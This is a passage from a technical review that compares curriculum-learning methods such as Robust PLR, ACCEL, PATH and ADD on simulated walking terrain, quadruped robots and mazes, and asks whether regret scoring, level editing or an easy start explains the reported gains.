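| Roughness | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.13 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.03 |
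| Stairs (never seen in training) | 0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.00 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |
| Extremely challenging | 0.01 ± 0.01 | 0.02 ± 0.01 | 0.12 ± 0.02 |

The last row covers 1,000 attempts per walker, each on a terrain with newly drawn parameters that met all three thresholds. ACCEL solved 12% of these terrains, and the other two methods solved almost none.

The experiment included no DR walkers, so it doesn't directly measure the gain over uniform sampling. Robust PLR looked weaker here than in the main experiment. With eight parameters, Robust PLR scored 53 points more than ALP-GMM on Hardcore. With five parameters and more training, the two solved Hardcore equally often, and ALP-GMM solved nearly three times as many of the pit courses. ACCEL stayed well ahead on Hardcore, but its lead over ALP-GMM on the pit courses was too small to be meaningful.

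Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested ACCEL's walkers on six of the hardest terrain settings that POET had produced. Average success rates ranged from 0% to 12%, and the overall average was about 3%. Nine of the 10 walkers solved at least one of the six settings at least once, but this is an undemanding standard with 100 attempts at each setting.

The comparison is unfair to ACCEL in one respect, because POET fixes the seed, so each specialist only has to master one exact stretch of ground, while ACCEL's walkers met a new stretch on every attempt. POET's specialists might do badly on any terrain but their own. Training POET takes a lot of computing, so the team did not do it themselves and could not test both kinds of walker under the same conditions.

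The paper also gives two figures for ACCEL's training steps as a share of POET's: less than 0.05% in the introduction and less than 0.5% in the results. POET trained for roughly 500 billion steps and ACCEL for 2.07 billion, or about 0.4%, so the figure in the results is the right one. That is for the main experiment; the 50,000 updates in the direct comparison would take about 3.5 billion steps, or 0.7%. POET still used more than 100 times as many steps as ACCEL, but not the 2,000 times implied by the introduction.

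### A shorter rerun

For *TRACED*, Geonwoo Cho and colleagues trained new walkers with DR, Robust PLR and ACCEL, running each method five times. They used the eight-parameter terrain and the publicly released code. ACCEL started on easy terrain, as usual. The table shows average returns after 20,000 updates.

| Terrain | DR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | ACCEL minus DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal course | 68.2 ± 44.7 | 97.7 ± 61.7 | 281.9 ± 3.7 | 214 |
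| Hardcore | −17.0 ± 5.8 | −23.7 ± 2.1 | 59.2 ± 25.5 | 76 |
| Stairs | −9.1 ± 7.7 | −10.2 ± 4.5 | −46.3 ± 5.8 | −37 |
| Pits | −26.0 ± 11.0 | −48.7 ± 12.2 | −64.9 ± 18.9 | −39 |
| Stumps | −25.5 ± 12.4 | −23.6 ± 2.9 | −67.2 ± 15.6 | −42 |
| Roughness | 0.2 ± 8.2 | −2.7 ± 9.5 | 213.5 ± 7.7 | 213 |
| Mean | −1.6 ± 8.8 | −1.9 ± 8.9 | 62.7 ± 8.9 | 64 |

Robust PLR did not outperform DR. With five runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±29 points, so a gain as large as the 41 points reported in 2022 is unlikely under these conditions.

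To save computing time, though, Cho and colleagues ran 4 copies of the simulator in parallel instead of 16, so each update used about a quarter as much experience. Over 20,000 updates, the students learned from 164 million steps, about a sixth of the 2022 total. Many of the DR and Robust PLR walkers had not learned to cross even the normal course. Cho and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair with fewer simulators, but they checked this only in mazes. The rerun suggests that Robust PLR doesn't help walkers early in training, but it can't show whether Robust PLR would have outperformed DR with more training.

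ACCEL's lead over DR shrank from 142 points in 2022 to 64 in the rerun, and it came from different terrains. In 2022, the lead was smallest on the normal course, because nearly all of DR's walkers could cross it. In the rerun, almost all of the lead came from the normal course and rough ground, with a smaller contribution from Hardcore, and ACCEL scored below DR on stairs, pits and stumps.

That does not necessarily mean that ACCEL's walkers were worse at those obstacles. Cho and colleagues also counted an attempt as solved if its return exceeded 230. On stairs, pits and stumps, DR's walkers solved no attempts, and ACCEL's solved 3%, 2% and 0%. Most likely, ACCEL's walkers kept moving and fell, while DR's more often stayed upright without getting far. A walker that has learned something can therefore get a lower return than one that has learned very little.

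The team also graded the terrains in ACCEL's buffer, using POET's thresholds plus one for stairs. After 20,000 updates, 91% met exactly one threshold and none met two. The terrain in the 2022 buffer became increasingly extreme, but that run had about ten times as much training experience and fewer parameters, so the two findings are compatible. Together they suggest that ACCEL needs a lot of training to reach hard terrain.

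Cho and colleagues' method keeps ACCEL's easy start and editing but changes how it scores terrain. It adds the error of a network that predicts the walker's next observation, and it favours a terrain if the student's estimated regret on other terrains falls after training on it. After 10,000 updates, the method averaged 90 points, compared with 50 for ACCEL. Better scoring may explain the gain, but it depended on the settings. The method averaged only 58 points across four nearby choices of weights, with one run each.

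### Reruns with longer training

Teoh and colleagues trained walkers for 30,000 updates, as in the 2022 experiment, with five runs per method. Robust PLR again did worse than ACCEL. Their best method, ACCEL with the added novelty score, reached an interquartile mean of close to 55% of the maximum return. Plain ACCEL scored lower than that, though it had reached close to 75% in 2022. The two figures for plain ACCEL may not cover exactly the same terrains, but a drop of more than 20 percentage points is hard to explain by that alone.

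Adding novelty improved Robust PLR on every terrain except stumps, where the two versions performed similarly. In 2022, Robust PLR had also barely improved on DR for stumps, so perhaps no way of choosing among random terrains helps much there. When Teoh and colleagues replaced regret with novelty, Robust PLR did about as well as before, but ACCEL did worse. Regret may therefore matter more when the method also edits terrain.

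Teoh and colleagues also measured how much of the space of possible situations and actions each student had experienced. Robust PLR's students covered 43.4% of it and ACCEL's covered 42.5%, so ACCEL's advantage did not come from more varied experience. They think it more likely that ACCEL's easy start and gradual changes helped.

Chung and colleagues matched the methods by simulation steps instead, which deals with the main objection to the 2022 comparison. Every method they trained got 2 billion steps, enough for about 62,500 updates with DR. (They copied PAIRED's scores from the 2022 paper because its training often broke down.)

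The paper's own method, ADD, generates terrain with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into terrain parameters in many small steps. This model was first trained on 10 million random terrains. During the walker's training, a second network predicts the range of returns the walker might get on a terrain. The estimated regret is the average of the best 30% of those predicted returns minus the overall average, and ADD steers the diffusion model toward terrain with high estimated regret. ADD needs no extra attempts to score terrain, so the walker learns from every step, as it does with DR.

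ADD averaged 149.6 points and had the highest return on all six terrains. DR and ADD had equal numbers of steps and updates, so extra simulation can't explain the difference. The terrain that ADD generated became easier during training, which suggests that a regret estimate can steer a curriculum away from impossible terrain. Without regret guidance, ADD still beat DR but did worse than full ADD. In theory, unguided ADD and DR should be identical, and Chung and colleagues suspect that they differed because the diffusion model was trained on a limited set of random terrains. Comparing full ADD with unguided ADD is therefore a better test of regret guidance than comparing full ADD with DR.

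With half the steps, ADD scored 127.4, more than Robust PLR scored with all of them. ACCEL scored lower than Robust PLR, reversing their 2022 order. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the extra attempts ACCEL uses to score edited terrain. That can't explain the reversal, because ACCEL and Robust PLR also used about 2 billion steps each in 2022. A better explanation is that Chung and colleagues drew ACCEL's terrain from the full range, because they regarded an easy start as prior knowledge. In 2022, that version of ACCEL led Robust PLR by only 38 points on average, and its results varied so much between runs that the lead could have been chance.

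The ranking of ADD and ACCEL also depends on how ACCEL starts. ADD beat the full-range version of ACCEL here, but in Cho and colleagues' shorter rerun, ACCEL with an easy start averaged 63 points and ADD averaged 15. ACCEL always beat Robust PLR when it had the easy start, though by widely varying margins. Without the easy start, it beat Robust PLR in one study and lost in the other.

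## Whether regret, editing or an easy start produces the walking gain

On the six walking terrains, ACCEL with an easy start scored 142 points more than DR. The easy start contributed the largest share of that gain, followed by replay by regret and then editing. These shares depend on the order in which one makes the changes, and none of the walking studies discussed here trained DR with an easy start, which would show how much easy terrain does by itself. Two studies from 2026 provide some of this evidence. One trained walkers on steadily harder terrain, at first without any regret score, and the other tested DR with easy terrain on four-legged robots. They suggest that much of the gain comes from starting easy and then raising the difficulty, and that regret is only one of the workable ways to raise it.

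### Three steps from DR to ACCEL

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports walking results for DR, Robust PLR, full-range ACCEL and ACCEL with an easy start. Each method after DR makes one main change to the method listed before it, so the difference between their scores is the number of points gained at that step.

| Terrain | Replay by regret | Editing | Easy start | Total gain over DR |
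|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal course | 42.2 | 12.8 | 1.2 | 56.2 |
| Hardcore | 58.8 | 80.7 | 72.7 | 212.2 |
| Stairs | 24.7 | 11.4 | 32.3 | 68.4 |
| Pits | 35.2 | 3.4 | 83.7 | 122.3 |
| Stumps | 12.9 | 37.1 | 144.2 | 194.2 |
| Roughness | 74.4 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 196.6 |
| Mean | 41.4 | 38.4 | 61.9 | 141.7 |
| Share of the mean gain | 29% | 27% | 44% | |

About 60% of the easy start's contribution came from pits and stumps, while about 70% of editing's came from Hardcore and rough ground. Perhaps this is because a walker can stop in front of a pit or stump and never learn to cross it, whereas on rough ground it can partly succeed and improve from there.

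The 41 points attributed to replay by regret also include any benefit from replay itself and from simulating about twice as many steps as DR. The step that adds editing also raises the replay rate from 0.5 to 0.9, but this barely changes the number of candidate terrains. For every nine terrains the student trains on, Robust PLR scores about nine new random terrains, and ACCEL scores nine edited terrains and about one random one. The main difference is that most of ACCEL's candidates are edited rather than random.

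The ranking of the steps is also uncertain, because the scores of full-range ACCEL varied so much between runs. Its standard error of 49.8 on stumps implies that the 10 walkers typically differed from their average by about 157 points, so some must have learned to cross stumps while others had not. With an easy start, the typical difference was only 34 points. On stumps, then, the easy start seems to have made success reliable as well as more common. (On pits the reverse happened, and the typical difference grew from 40 points to 124.)

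The easy start leads editing by 23.5 points. That is only about one standard error, even on the most favourable assumption that errors on different terrains are unrelated. The data therefore can't establish that the easy start matters more than editing.

### The missing run

Replay by regret, editing and an easy start can each be on or off, which gives eight combinations. The split above uses only four of them, and it measures the effect of the easy start after the other two changes are in place.

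Suppose DR with an easy start scored 150. The easy start, if introduced first, would then add 89 points, leaving 53 for replay and editing together. If DR with an easy start instead scored 61, the same as ordinary DR, the easy start would add nothing by itself, and its 62 points would come from its combination with the other changes.

Some of the gain probably comes from combining editing with an easy start. Edits are small, so editing alone will take a long time to make a buffer of overly hard random terrain useful. Small edits to easy terrain can be useful sooner.

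The easy start also depends on editing. In the easy-start version of ACCEL, the generator produces only easy terrain throughout training, and all harder terrain comes from edits. Without editing, the walker would never see a tall stump. "DR with an easy start" could therefore mean staying on easy terrain, mixing easy and hard terrain, switching to the full range, or widening the range gradually. Only widening the range gradually would test rising difficulty without regret.

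Parker-Holder and colleagues found in an ablation that an easy start was more important than editing. The ablation appears to compare the same versions as the split above, in the same order (Robust PLR, then editing, then the easy start), so it does not independently confirm that split.

The gains split very differently in mazes. Students trained with DR solved the test mazes in 62% of attempts, compared with 71% for Robust PLR, 88% for ACCEL with the random generator and 90% for ACCEL with an easy start. Editing added 17 percentage points and the easy start only 2. The random generator places between 0 and 60 blocks, so roughly one maze in six has 10 blocks or fewer, and DR already gives students plenty of easy practice. A random walking terrain is easy only if its stumps, pits, stairs and roughness are all mild.

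Parker-Holder and colleagues also tested editing more directly in mazes, by replacing the edited mazes with an equal number of random ones. After 10,000 updates, students solved 58% of attempts without editing and 79% with it. They also trained an editor to make changes that raised positive value loss, but students trained on its mazes solved 74%, no better than with random edits. They report neither test for walking.

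### Raising difficulty without a regret score

PATH, the method in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, comes closest to removing regret from a walking curriculum. It starts with the same easy terrain as ACCEL and uses the same edit sizes, but its edits can only make terrain harder.

In the random phase, the method picks uniformly among 1,000 paths. A path advances by one to three small increases in difficulty once the walker's average return reaches 150. The method replaces a path with a new one after 20 unsuccessful turns on the same terrain.

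The active phase, which adds positive value loss, begins after at least 200 paths have ended. In walking, this happened at 8,000 updates.

Liu and Chen trained five walkers with each method for 20,000 updates and tested them on 128 versions of each terrain.

| Terrain | DR | Robust PLR | ACCEL | PATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal course | 265.2 ± 27.2 | 311.5 ± 2.2 | 312.5 ± 4.9 | 321.6 ± 1.1 |
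| Hardcore | 31.5 ± 10.1 | 81.8 ± 11.0 | 183.6 ± 10.1 | 240.5 ± 9.0 |
| Stairs | 37.5 ± 7.6 | 44.2 ± 5.1 | 53.7 ± 11.9 | 177.6 ± 23.7 |
| Pits | 21.5 ± 8.1 | 38.1 ± 7.3 | 39.1 ± 12.0 | 229.6 ± 21.8 |
| Stumps | −19.9 ± 8.0 | 19.5 ± 8.0 | 93.4 ± 31.7 | 238.9 ± 15.7 |
| Roughness | 66.8 ± 20.9 | 123.5 ± 16.1 | 230.6 ± 14.5 | 266.9 ± 5.2 |
| Mean | 67.1 | 103.1 | 152.2 | 245.8 |

Robust PLR led DR by 36 points, close to the 41 points in 2022, but the methods again had equal numbers of updates, not equal amounts of simulation. Liu and Chen report averages after 10,000 updates of 52 for DR, 69 for Robust PLR, 142 for ACCEL and 198 for PATH. Robust PLR uses about as much simulation in 10,000 updates as DR does in 20,000, so its 69 can be compared with DR's later score of 67. That leaves a lead of only 2 points, though with five runs per method the difference could easily be off by 20 points or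 more. ACCEL, with nearly the same amount of simulation, is still 75 points ahead of DR. This suggests that replay by regret contributes little to walking without editing and an easy start.

Liu and Chen plotted the walking scores of the two phases separately but did not tabulate them. On pits, the random phase alone improved quickly and then levelled off. The active phase alone started slowly but eventually overtook the random phase. By 20,000 updates, its returns on the test terrains were comparable to the full method's, but a run took about 160 hours instead of 100. The full method did better than either phase alone on 1,000 random terrains.

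For mazes, they give the share of attempts solved in a shorter experiment:

| Method | After 5,000 updates | After 10,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| DR | 17% | 18% |
| Robust PLR | 19% | 38% |
| ACCEL | 30% | 56% |
| PATH, active phase only | 33% | 59% |
| PATH, random phase only | 35% | 70% |
| PATH, both phases | 35% | 76% |

The random phase alone scored 14 percentage points higher than ACCEL. Using regret for the second half of training added another 6 points, but that gain could be chance because most of the standard errors are about 10 points.

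The clearest evidence that order matters in walking comes from an experiment in which Liu and Chen replaced some of a path's steps to slightly harder terrain with jumps to random terrain. After 10,000 updates, the average return was 198 with no random jumps, 185 with 10% random jumps, 168 with 30% and 139 with 50%. Replacing half of the steps removed about 40% of PATH's lead over DR, even though the paths still began on easy terrain and the active phase still used the same regret score.

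Waiting for the walker to master each terrain seems to matter less. In another version, every terrain got 20 turns regardless of the return, and the walkers still averaged 217 on the test terrains after 20,000 updates. But on the 1,000 random terrains their average return was −6, compared with 43 for standard PATH.

In PATH, performance kept improving in the active phase after it had stalled in the random phase, so the regret score seems to help find what the walker still can't do. The random phase also needs information that regret-based methods do not, namely which changes make terrain harder and what return counts as success.

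The ACCEL walkers in this comparison averaged 152 points, closer to the 141 of full-range ACCEL in 2022 than to the 203 of the easy-start version, and their scores on stairs and pits also resemble the full-range ones. This is puzzling because Liu and Chen list the usual easy starting values. They trained for a third fewer updates, which may fully explain the gap from the easy-start version. But if the generator actually used the full range, part of PATH's 94-point lead over ACCEL would come from the easy start.

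### Easy terrain on four-legged robots

Gilewicz and colleagues ran the missing comparison on simulated quadrupeds. They trained five robots (W01-TEK, Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot) with 14 curricula and five runs each, for a total of 350 runs. All the curricula for a given robot had the same number of environment steps, including those used only for scoring. (PAIRED and its variants got extra steps for the second student.)

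Eight parameters control the slopes, stairs, bumps, gaps and blocks. A difficulty setting from 0 (flat ground) to 1 scales a random terrain, so at 0.25 each feature reaches at most a quarter of its range. The two easier versions of DR are *DR-easy*, which keeps the difficulty at 0.1, and *DR-mixed*, which varies it randomly between 0 and 1. An attempt succeeds if the robot travels a set distance without falling. The next table gives success rates for Go1.

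| Curriculum | Difficulty 0.25 | Difficulty 0.5 | Full difficulty | Held-out terrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 34.9% | 18.8% | 3.9% | 30.2% |
| Robust PLR | 45.9% | 29.8% | 8.3% | 38.3% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 39.3% | 16.0% | 45.1% |
| DR-easy | 61.6% | 46.8% | 13.2% | 38.6% |
| DR-mixed | 61.2% | 48.1% | 15.8% | 42.5% |
| Success-driven curriculum | 62.3% | 50.6% | 19.1% | 45.8% |

Giving DR easy terrain (DR-easy) raised its success rate at difficulty 0.25 by 27 percentage points, more than ACCEL's total gain of 19. But that test favors DR-easy, because its training terrain is much closer to the test terrain than DR's is. DR-easy still led ACCEL at difficulty 0.5 but fell behind at full difficulty and on the held-out terrain of regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks.

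The choice of test can't explain why DR-easy beat DR. At full difficulty, the test terrain comes from the same distribution that DR trained on, while DR-easy never trained above a tenth of that difficulty. DR-easy still succeeded in more than three times as many attempts. Go1 seems to have learned so little from training on hard terrain that training on easy terrain prepared it better, even for hard terrain.

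Go1's held-out results also show that the split depends on the order of the steps, with replay by regret and easy terrain each accounting for more than half of the gain when added first. ACCEL's total gain over DR was 14.9 percentage points. If replay by regret is added first, it accounts for 8.1 points, leaving 6.8 for editing and easy terrain. If easy terrain is added first, it accounts for 8.4 points, leaving 6.5 for replay and editing.

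The held-out results for all five robots are more mixed:

| Curriculum | W01-TEK | Go1 | Go2 | Barkour | Spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 52.5% | 30.2% | 20.4% | 22.3% | 9.9% |
| Robust PLR | 55.1% | 38.3% | 24.1% | 37.0% | 10.2% |
| DR-easy | 55.4% | 38.6% | 23.8% | 28.3% | 8.0% |
| DR-mixed | 58.5% | 42.5% | 27.4% | 34.2% | 11.8% |
| ACCEL | 57.5% | 45.1% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 17.1% |
| ACCEL scored by learning progress | 55.3% | 40.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% | 9.0% |
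| Success-driven curriculum | 58.9% | 45.8% | 27.7% | 42.8% | 11.9% |

DR-mixed achieved all of ACCEL's gain over DR on W01-TEK and more than half of it on every other robot except Spot. DR-easy achieved more than half on only two robots. Easy terrain therefore helps a great deal, but a robot trained only on easy terrain loses some of the benefit.

Replay by regret also helped some robots. At difficulty 0.25, Robust PLR significantly outperformed DR on Go1 and Barkour, but not on the other three robots. On Barkour's held-out terrain, it also beat both easier versions of DR.

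The best evidence for regret comes from changing only ACCEL's score. In one version, Gilewicz and colleagues kept the easy start and the edits but replaced positive value loss with *learning progress*, the change in the robot's return since its last visit to a terrain. Held-out success fell on all five robots, by 2 to 10 percentage points, to within about 2 points of DR-easy's. The easy start and edits were therefore not enough to produce the gain, and the choice of score mattered. One possible reason is that a newly edited terrain scores zero for learning progress on its first visit, so the score initially does little to favour harder versions. Positive value loss can favour them immediately if the robot's return is higher than it predicted.

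The success-driven curriculum also raises difficulty, but without a regret score or a buffer. It adapts a method that Rudin and colleagues introduced in 2021 and that is now standard for legged robots. It trains on 256 random terrains, each with 11 difficulty settings. A terrain gets one setting harder when at least half of the robots on it succeed, and one setting easier when they cover less than half the distance they should have. After the hardest setting, it returns to a random one.

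The success-driven curriculum was the best, or not significantly worse than the best, in 13 of the 20 combinations of robot and test. The same was true of ACCEL in 11 combinations, and of DR and Robust PLR in none. This count is a rough measure, because a method with very erratic results can qualify only because its average is uncertain. On held-out terrain alone, the success-driven curriculum scored higher than ACCEL on three robots and lower on two, so the two methods look about equally good there.

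Comparing the curricula at equal simulation steps somewhat favors those that don't use episodes for scoring. On Go1, ACCEL trained its robots on 786 million of its 1 billion steps, while DR-easy trained on all 1 billion. Success rates on Go1 and Barkour were still rising when training ended, so more training could change how the methods rank.

### From four legs to two

At difficulty 0.25, the rankings of the 14 curricula were fairly similar on four of the quadrupeds but tended to be reversed on Spot. DR-easy scored slightly below DR on Spot in every test. If a ranking doesn't carry over from Go1 to Spot, it may not carry over to a two-legged walker in a two-dimensional world.

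The quadrupeds also have a much shorter distance to cover than the walker. Each one starts on a flat disc and has to finish about a metre away, adjusted for its size. The terrain reaches its full height about three quarters of a metre from the start, so a quadruped has to cross only about a quarter of a metre of full-height terrain. The walker has to cross a whole course of obstacles, where a gait learned on easy ground is more likely to fail.

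The quadrupeds also cannot see the terrain. During training, the value function receives a map of the ground ahead, but the policy does not, so the robot needs a gait that copes with whatever is underfoot. It may learn such a gait quite well on easy terrain. The walker has lidar and can respond to a particular obstacle. It may not learn to get over a stump of height 2 by practicing on stumps of height 0.4.

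However, an easy start may matter more for the walker than for the quadrupeds, because the walker may learn to stand still on hard terrain. The quadrupeds' task is to follow a commanded speed, which they can't do by standing still. If easy terrain helps mainly by keeping the walker from learning to stand still, the quadruped results could understate its value for the walker.

Training walkers with DR-easy and DR-mixed would address this. A third group could keep ACCEL's easy start and edits but choose terrain for replay at random, which would isolate the effect of the regret score. None of the three groups needs scoring episodes, so each run should take about as long as Liu and Chen's DR runs, roughly 60 hours. Training ten walkers per group would take about 1,800 hours on a single graphics processor.

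## How the range of terrain parameters affects the comparison

The 2022 walking experiments drew terrain from a range so wide that a random course was almost never easy. Uniform sampling wastes more training when a larger share of levels teach nothing, so the range could account for much of the gap between DR and the regret-based methods. In mazes and in a small grid of lava, Robust PLR's lead over DR nearly vanished when researchers changed how they drew the random levels. Walking experiments with a different kind of curriculum gave more mixed evidence. Widening the range hurt uniform sampling, but the curriculum also seems to have outperformed uniform sampling on a range that suited the walker.

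### What the 2022 range contains

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* gives these limits for ordinary random terrain and for ACCEL's easy start:

| Terrain property | Full range | Easy start | Easy start as a share of the full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0 to 5 | 0 to 0.4 | 8% |
| Stair height | 0 to 5 | 0 to 0.4 | 8% |
| Stair steps | 1 to 9 | 1 | 11% |
| Roughness | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.6 | 6% |
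| Pit gap | 0 to 10 | 0 to 0.8 | 8% |

If the simulator made one uniform draw for each property, about 13% of terrains (0.48 × 0.60 × 0.45) would fall below all three of POET's difficulty thresholds, which are 2.4 for stumps, 6 for pits and 4.5 for roughness. Another 39% would meet one threshold, 37% would meet two, and 11% would meet all three.

These shares are approximate because the real sampler draws both a minimum and a maximum for stump height, stair height and pit gap. POET's stump and pit thresholds apply to the top of each range. If the larger draw sets that top, only 4% of terrains fall below all three thresholds and 27% meet all three.

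The paired draws matter even more for easy terrain. With one draw per property, the beginner that can handle only the lowest fifth of each range could cross about one terrain in 3,000. But a course has only low stumps if the minimum and maximum are both low, so all eight draws have to land in the lowest fifth, which happens about once in 390,000 terrains. A random terrain falls within the easy-start limits about once in 570 million.

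DR goes through at least 480,000 terrains in a run of 30,000 updates, and more if the walker often falls early. Only a handful of these may be easy enough for this beginner to cross from end to end. DR's walkers still learned to walk, since they could practise on the ground before the first obstacle. They mainly lacked practice on low obstacles.

Halving every maximum would multiply the share of crossable terrain by 2⁸, or 256, to about one in 1,500. This could widen Robust PLR's lead, because it searches the same random terrain as DR and can replay only courses it has sampled. Among 480,000 samples from the full range, it would find about one terrain that the beginner could cross. In the halved range it would find about 300, enough to fill nearly a third of its buffer, while DR would still spend over 99.9% of its episodes on terrain the beginner couldn't cross. As the range narrows further,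 the lead might not shrink until a large share of random terrain is learnable.

### Taller stumps and flatter ground

The most direct evidence from bipedal walking on the effect of parameter ranges concerns ALP-GMM, which follows learning progress instead of regret. It compares the student's return on a terrain with its earlier return on a similar one, and treats a large change in either direction as a sign that practice there is having an effect. It then clusters recent terrains and samples more from the clusters where returns are changing most. In 2019, its creators studied how well it works with different proportions of unlearnable terrain.

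In *TeachMyAgent*, Romac, Portelas and colleagues (2021) compared seven curriculum methods against uniform sampling on the two-parameter Stump Tracks terrain. They trained 32 walkers per method for 20 million steps, using the soft actor-critic algorithm rather than PPO. They tested every walker on the same 100 terrains, with stump heights spread evenly from 0 to 3, and counted a terrain as mastered if the walker's return exceeded 230.

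In one experiment, they raised the maximum stump height in the training range from 3 to 9, which they estimated made almost 80% of the range infeasible. Stumps above 3, which they consider impossible for this walker, account for two-thirds of the range. In the other experiment, they lowered the minimum to −3 and treated negative heights as zero, so half of the range was flat ground.

The table gives the share of test terrains mastered. It includes automatic domain randomization (ADR), which starts from a single terrain and widens the range when the student masters terrain at its edge.

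| Range of stump heights | Uniform sampling | ALP-GMM | ADR, random start | ADR, easy start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 (original) | about 30% | 47.1% | 24.1% | 43.4% |
| 0 to 9 (mostly infeasible) | 18.0% | 43.5% | 7.8% | 45.3% |
| −3 to 3 (half flat) | 18.0% | 43.0% | 22.2% | 32.5% |

The 30% is an inference, because Romac and colleagues report scores on the original range only for the curriculum methods. In another experiment, they divided the range into equal blocks and shuffled them. Shuffling doesn't affect a uniform sampler, so its 30.3% score there should be a good estimate if that experiment used the original limits.

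Uniform sampling lost about 12 percentage points in each altered range, and ALP-GMM lost about 4. But a second set of ALP-GMM runs on the original range scored 52.1%, so its true loss may be larger. ALP-GMM led by roughly 17 to 22 points in the original range, depending on which runs are used, and by 25 in the others. The altered ranges therefore widened the lead, but most of it was already present in the original range. Tuning may have contributed to the lead, since the team tried about 70 settings for each curriculum method and uniform sampling has none to tune.

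Adding flat ground made DR worse here, which is surprising because adding easy terrain helped it on most of the quadrupeds. The original range probably contained enough low stumps already, so the walker spent training time on flat ground without learning much more. Easy terrain seems to help when it is scarce, as it is in the 2022 walking range.

ADR is also close to one of the runs missing from the ACCEL comparison, DR with an easy start and a gradually widening range. With an easy start, ADR scored about the same whether the tallest stumps were 3 or 9. In the taller range, it scored two and a half times as high as uniform sampling and nearly as high as ALP-GMM with the same easy start (48.4%), without using a regret score. When it started from random terrain, which was usually impossible, it did worse than uniform sampling. These results are roughly what one would expect if order matters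 most.

Adapting to the student does not guarantee a large gain over uniform sampling. Students trained in the taller range with RIAC, another method based on learning progress, mastered 20.5% of the test terrains, barely more than those trained with uniform sampling. None of the seven methods selects levels by regret, so these results don't show how Robust PLR or ACCEL would have performed.

ALP-GMM did much less well on the 2022 walker, though its average of 79 points still beat DR's 61. About four-fifths of that lead came from the pits course, and ALP-GMM scored below DR on stumps and rough ground. Parker-Holder and colleagues point to the increase from two parameters to eight. Finding a similar earlier terrain is harder when eight parameters can differ, and each added parameter also makes easy terrain rarer. With the five-parameter walker, about one terrain in 3,000 would have every draw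 in the lowest fifth of its range, 125 times the share with eight parameters, even though the maxima are the same. ALP-GMM compared better with Robust PLR on the five-parameter walker, but training was also longer there, so the number of parameters may not be the reason.

### Mazes and lava

In the 2021 maze experiments, Jiang and colleagues changed the range for domain randomization and the regret-based methods together. Their generator places blocks one at a time, and placing a block on an occupied cell does nothing. With 25 attempts, blocks fill about 14% of a random maze's 169 cells. With 50 attempts, they fill about 26%.

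After training on the sparser mazes, with 25 blocks, DR's students failed almost every attempt at two test mazes with many dead ends, while Robust PLR's students succeeded in about 60% and 40% of attempts. With 50 blocks, DR largely caught up, even on the two test mazes that remained difficult. The 50-block students also trained for longer, which probably explains part of DR's improvement. When Robust PLR trained for that long with 25 blocks, its average rose from about 60% to 70%.

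The range also affected an earlier comparison. In the 2020 experiments that introduced PAIRED, the DR baseline could place at most 25 blocks, apparently half as many as PAIRED's generator could. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods the same limit, DR did better than PAIRED at both 25 and 50 blocks.

The lava experiment in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* shows that the comparison depends on how the random generator samples within its limits, as well as on the limits themselves. The student had to cross a 7 by 7 grid without touching lava, and the generator could place up to 20 lava tiles. One version sampled each tile separately, so the number of lava tiles tended to stay near its average. The other first drew a number from 0 to 20 and then placed that many, which made nearly empty grids much more common.

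Averaged over the four tests, DR scored 0.25 with the tile-by-tile generator and 0.38 with the other. Robust PLR scored 0.37 and 0.38, so its lead over DR nearly disappeared. ACCEL, which starts from empty rooms, still led with 0.47. Each method had only five runs, and some standard errors were above 0.15, so chance could explain much of the difference. Even so, the meaning of "uniform" depends on what the generator draws. A walking generator could similarly draw an overall difficulty first and then scale all eight parameters by it, much as DR-mixed does for quadrupeds.

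The maze results suggest that DR could catch up in walking too, but with easier levels rather than the harder ones it needed in mazes. An impossible maze only wastes an episode, whereas a walker that trains on courses full of tall stumps can learn to stand still. Narrowing the terrain range might therefore help DR more than the share of learnable terrain implies, though it might help Robust PLR for the same reason.

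A simple test would be to cap each property at the value used in the single-obstacle courses, such as 2 for stumps. All six test terrains would still lie inside the range, and the beginner described earlier could cross about one random terrain in 700. If Robust PLR's lead over DR were then much smaller than the 41 points measured in 2022, the wide range would explain most of that 41-point lead. A larger lead would suggest that the full range had left Robust PLR short of useful terrain too.

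### One range for five robots

The quadruped benchmark is a rough version of this test, because one range was much harder for some robots than for others. Gilewicz and colleagues set the limits using the robot W01-TEK, so that random terrain was "neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable", then scaled the terrain to the size of each other robot. The leads below are in percentage points.

| Robot | DR's success at difficulty 0.25 | Robust PLR's lead at difficulty 0.25 | Robust PLR's lead on held-out terrain |
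|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | 84.5% | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Go1 | 34.9% | 11.0 | 8.1 |
| Barkour | 20.9% | 12.6 | 14.7 |
| Go2 | 20.0% | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Spot | 14.9% | −0.6 | 0.3 |

Robust PLR gained little over DR on W01-TEK, the robot for which the team had chosen the terrain range. It gained most on Go1 and Barkour, for which the same terrain was much harder, and nothing on Spot, for which it was harder still. This fits the idea that selection helps least when nearly all or nearly none of the random levels are useful. DR's success rate already being close to 100% does not fully explain the small gain on W01-TEK, because on held-out terrain DR succeeded only 52.5% of the time and Robust PLR's lead was still small.

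Five robots are too few to establish such a pattern, and Go2 doesn't fit it very well. The robots also differ in many ways besides how difficult the terrain is for them. For example, W01-TEK has a different kind of leg and trained for 300 million steps instead of 1 billion.

### Who should choose the range

A supporter of regret-based curricula could reply that if DR works only after someone has found a good range, the purpose of a curriculum is to cope with a bad one. Jiang and colleagues make much the same argument about their mazes. They take the effect of the block limit as evidence that the training distribution needs adapting, and the 25-block results as evidence that replay adapts it effectively.

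This defence of Robust PLR is fair for mazes but weaker for walking, where its walkers still fell far short of crossing most of the test terrains. ACCEL did far better, but its best version started with easy terrain, from a range that people chose by hand. Parker-Holder and colleagues acknowledge that starting with the simplest case may not always be possible.

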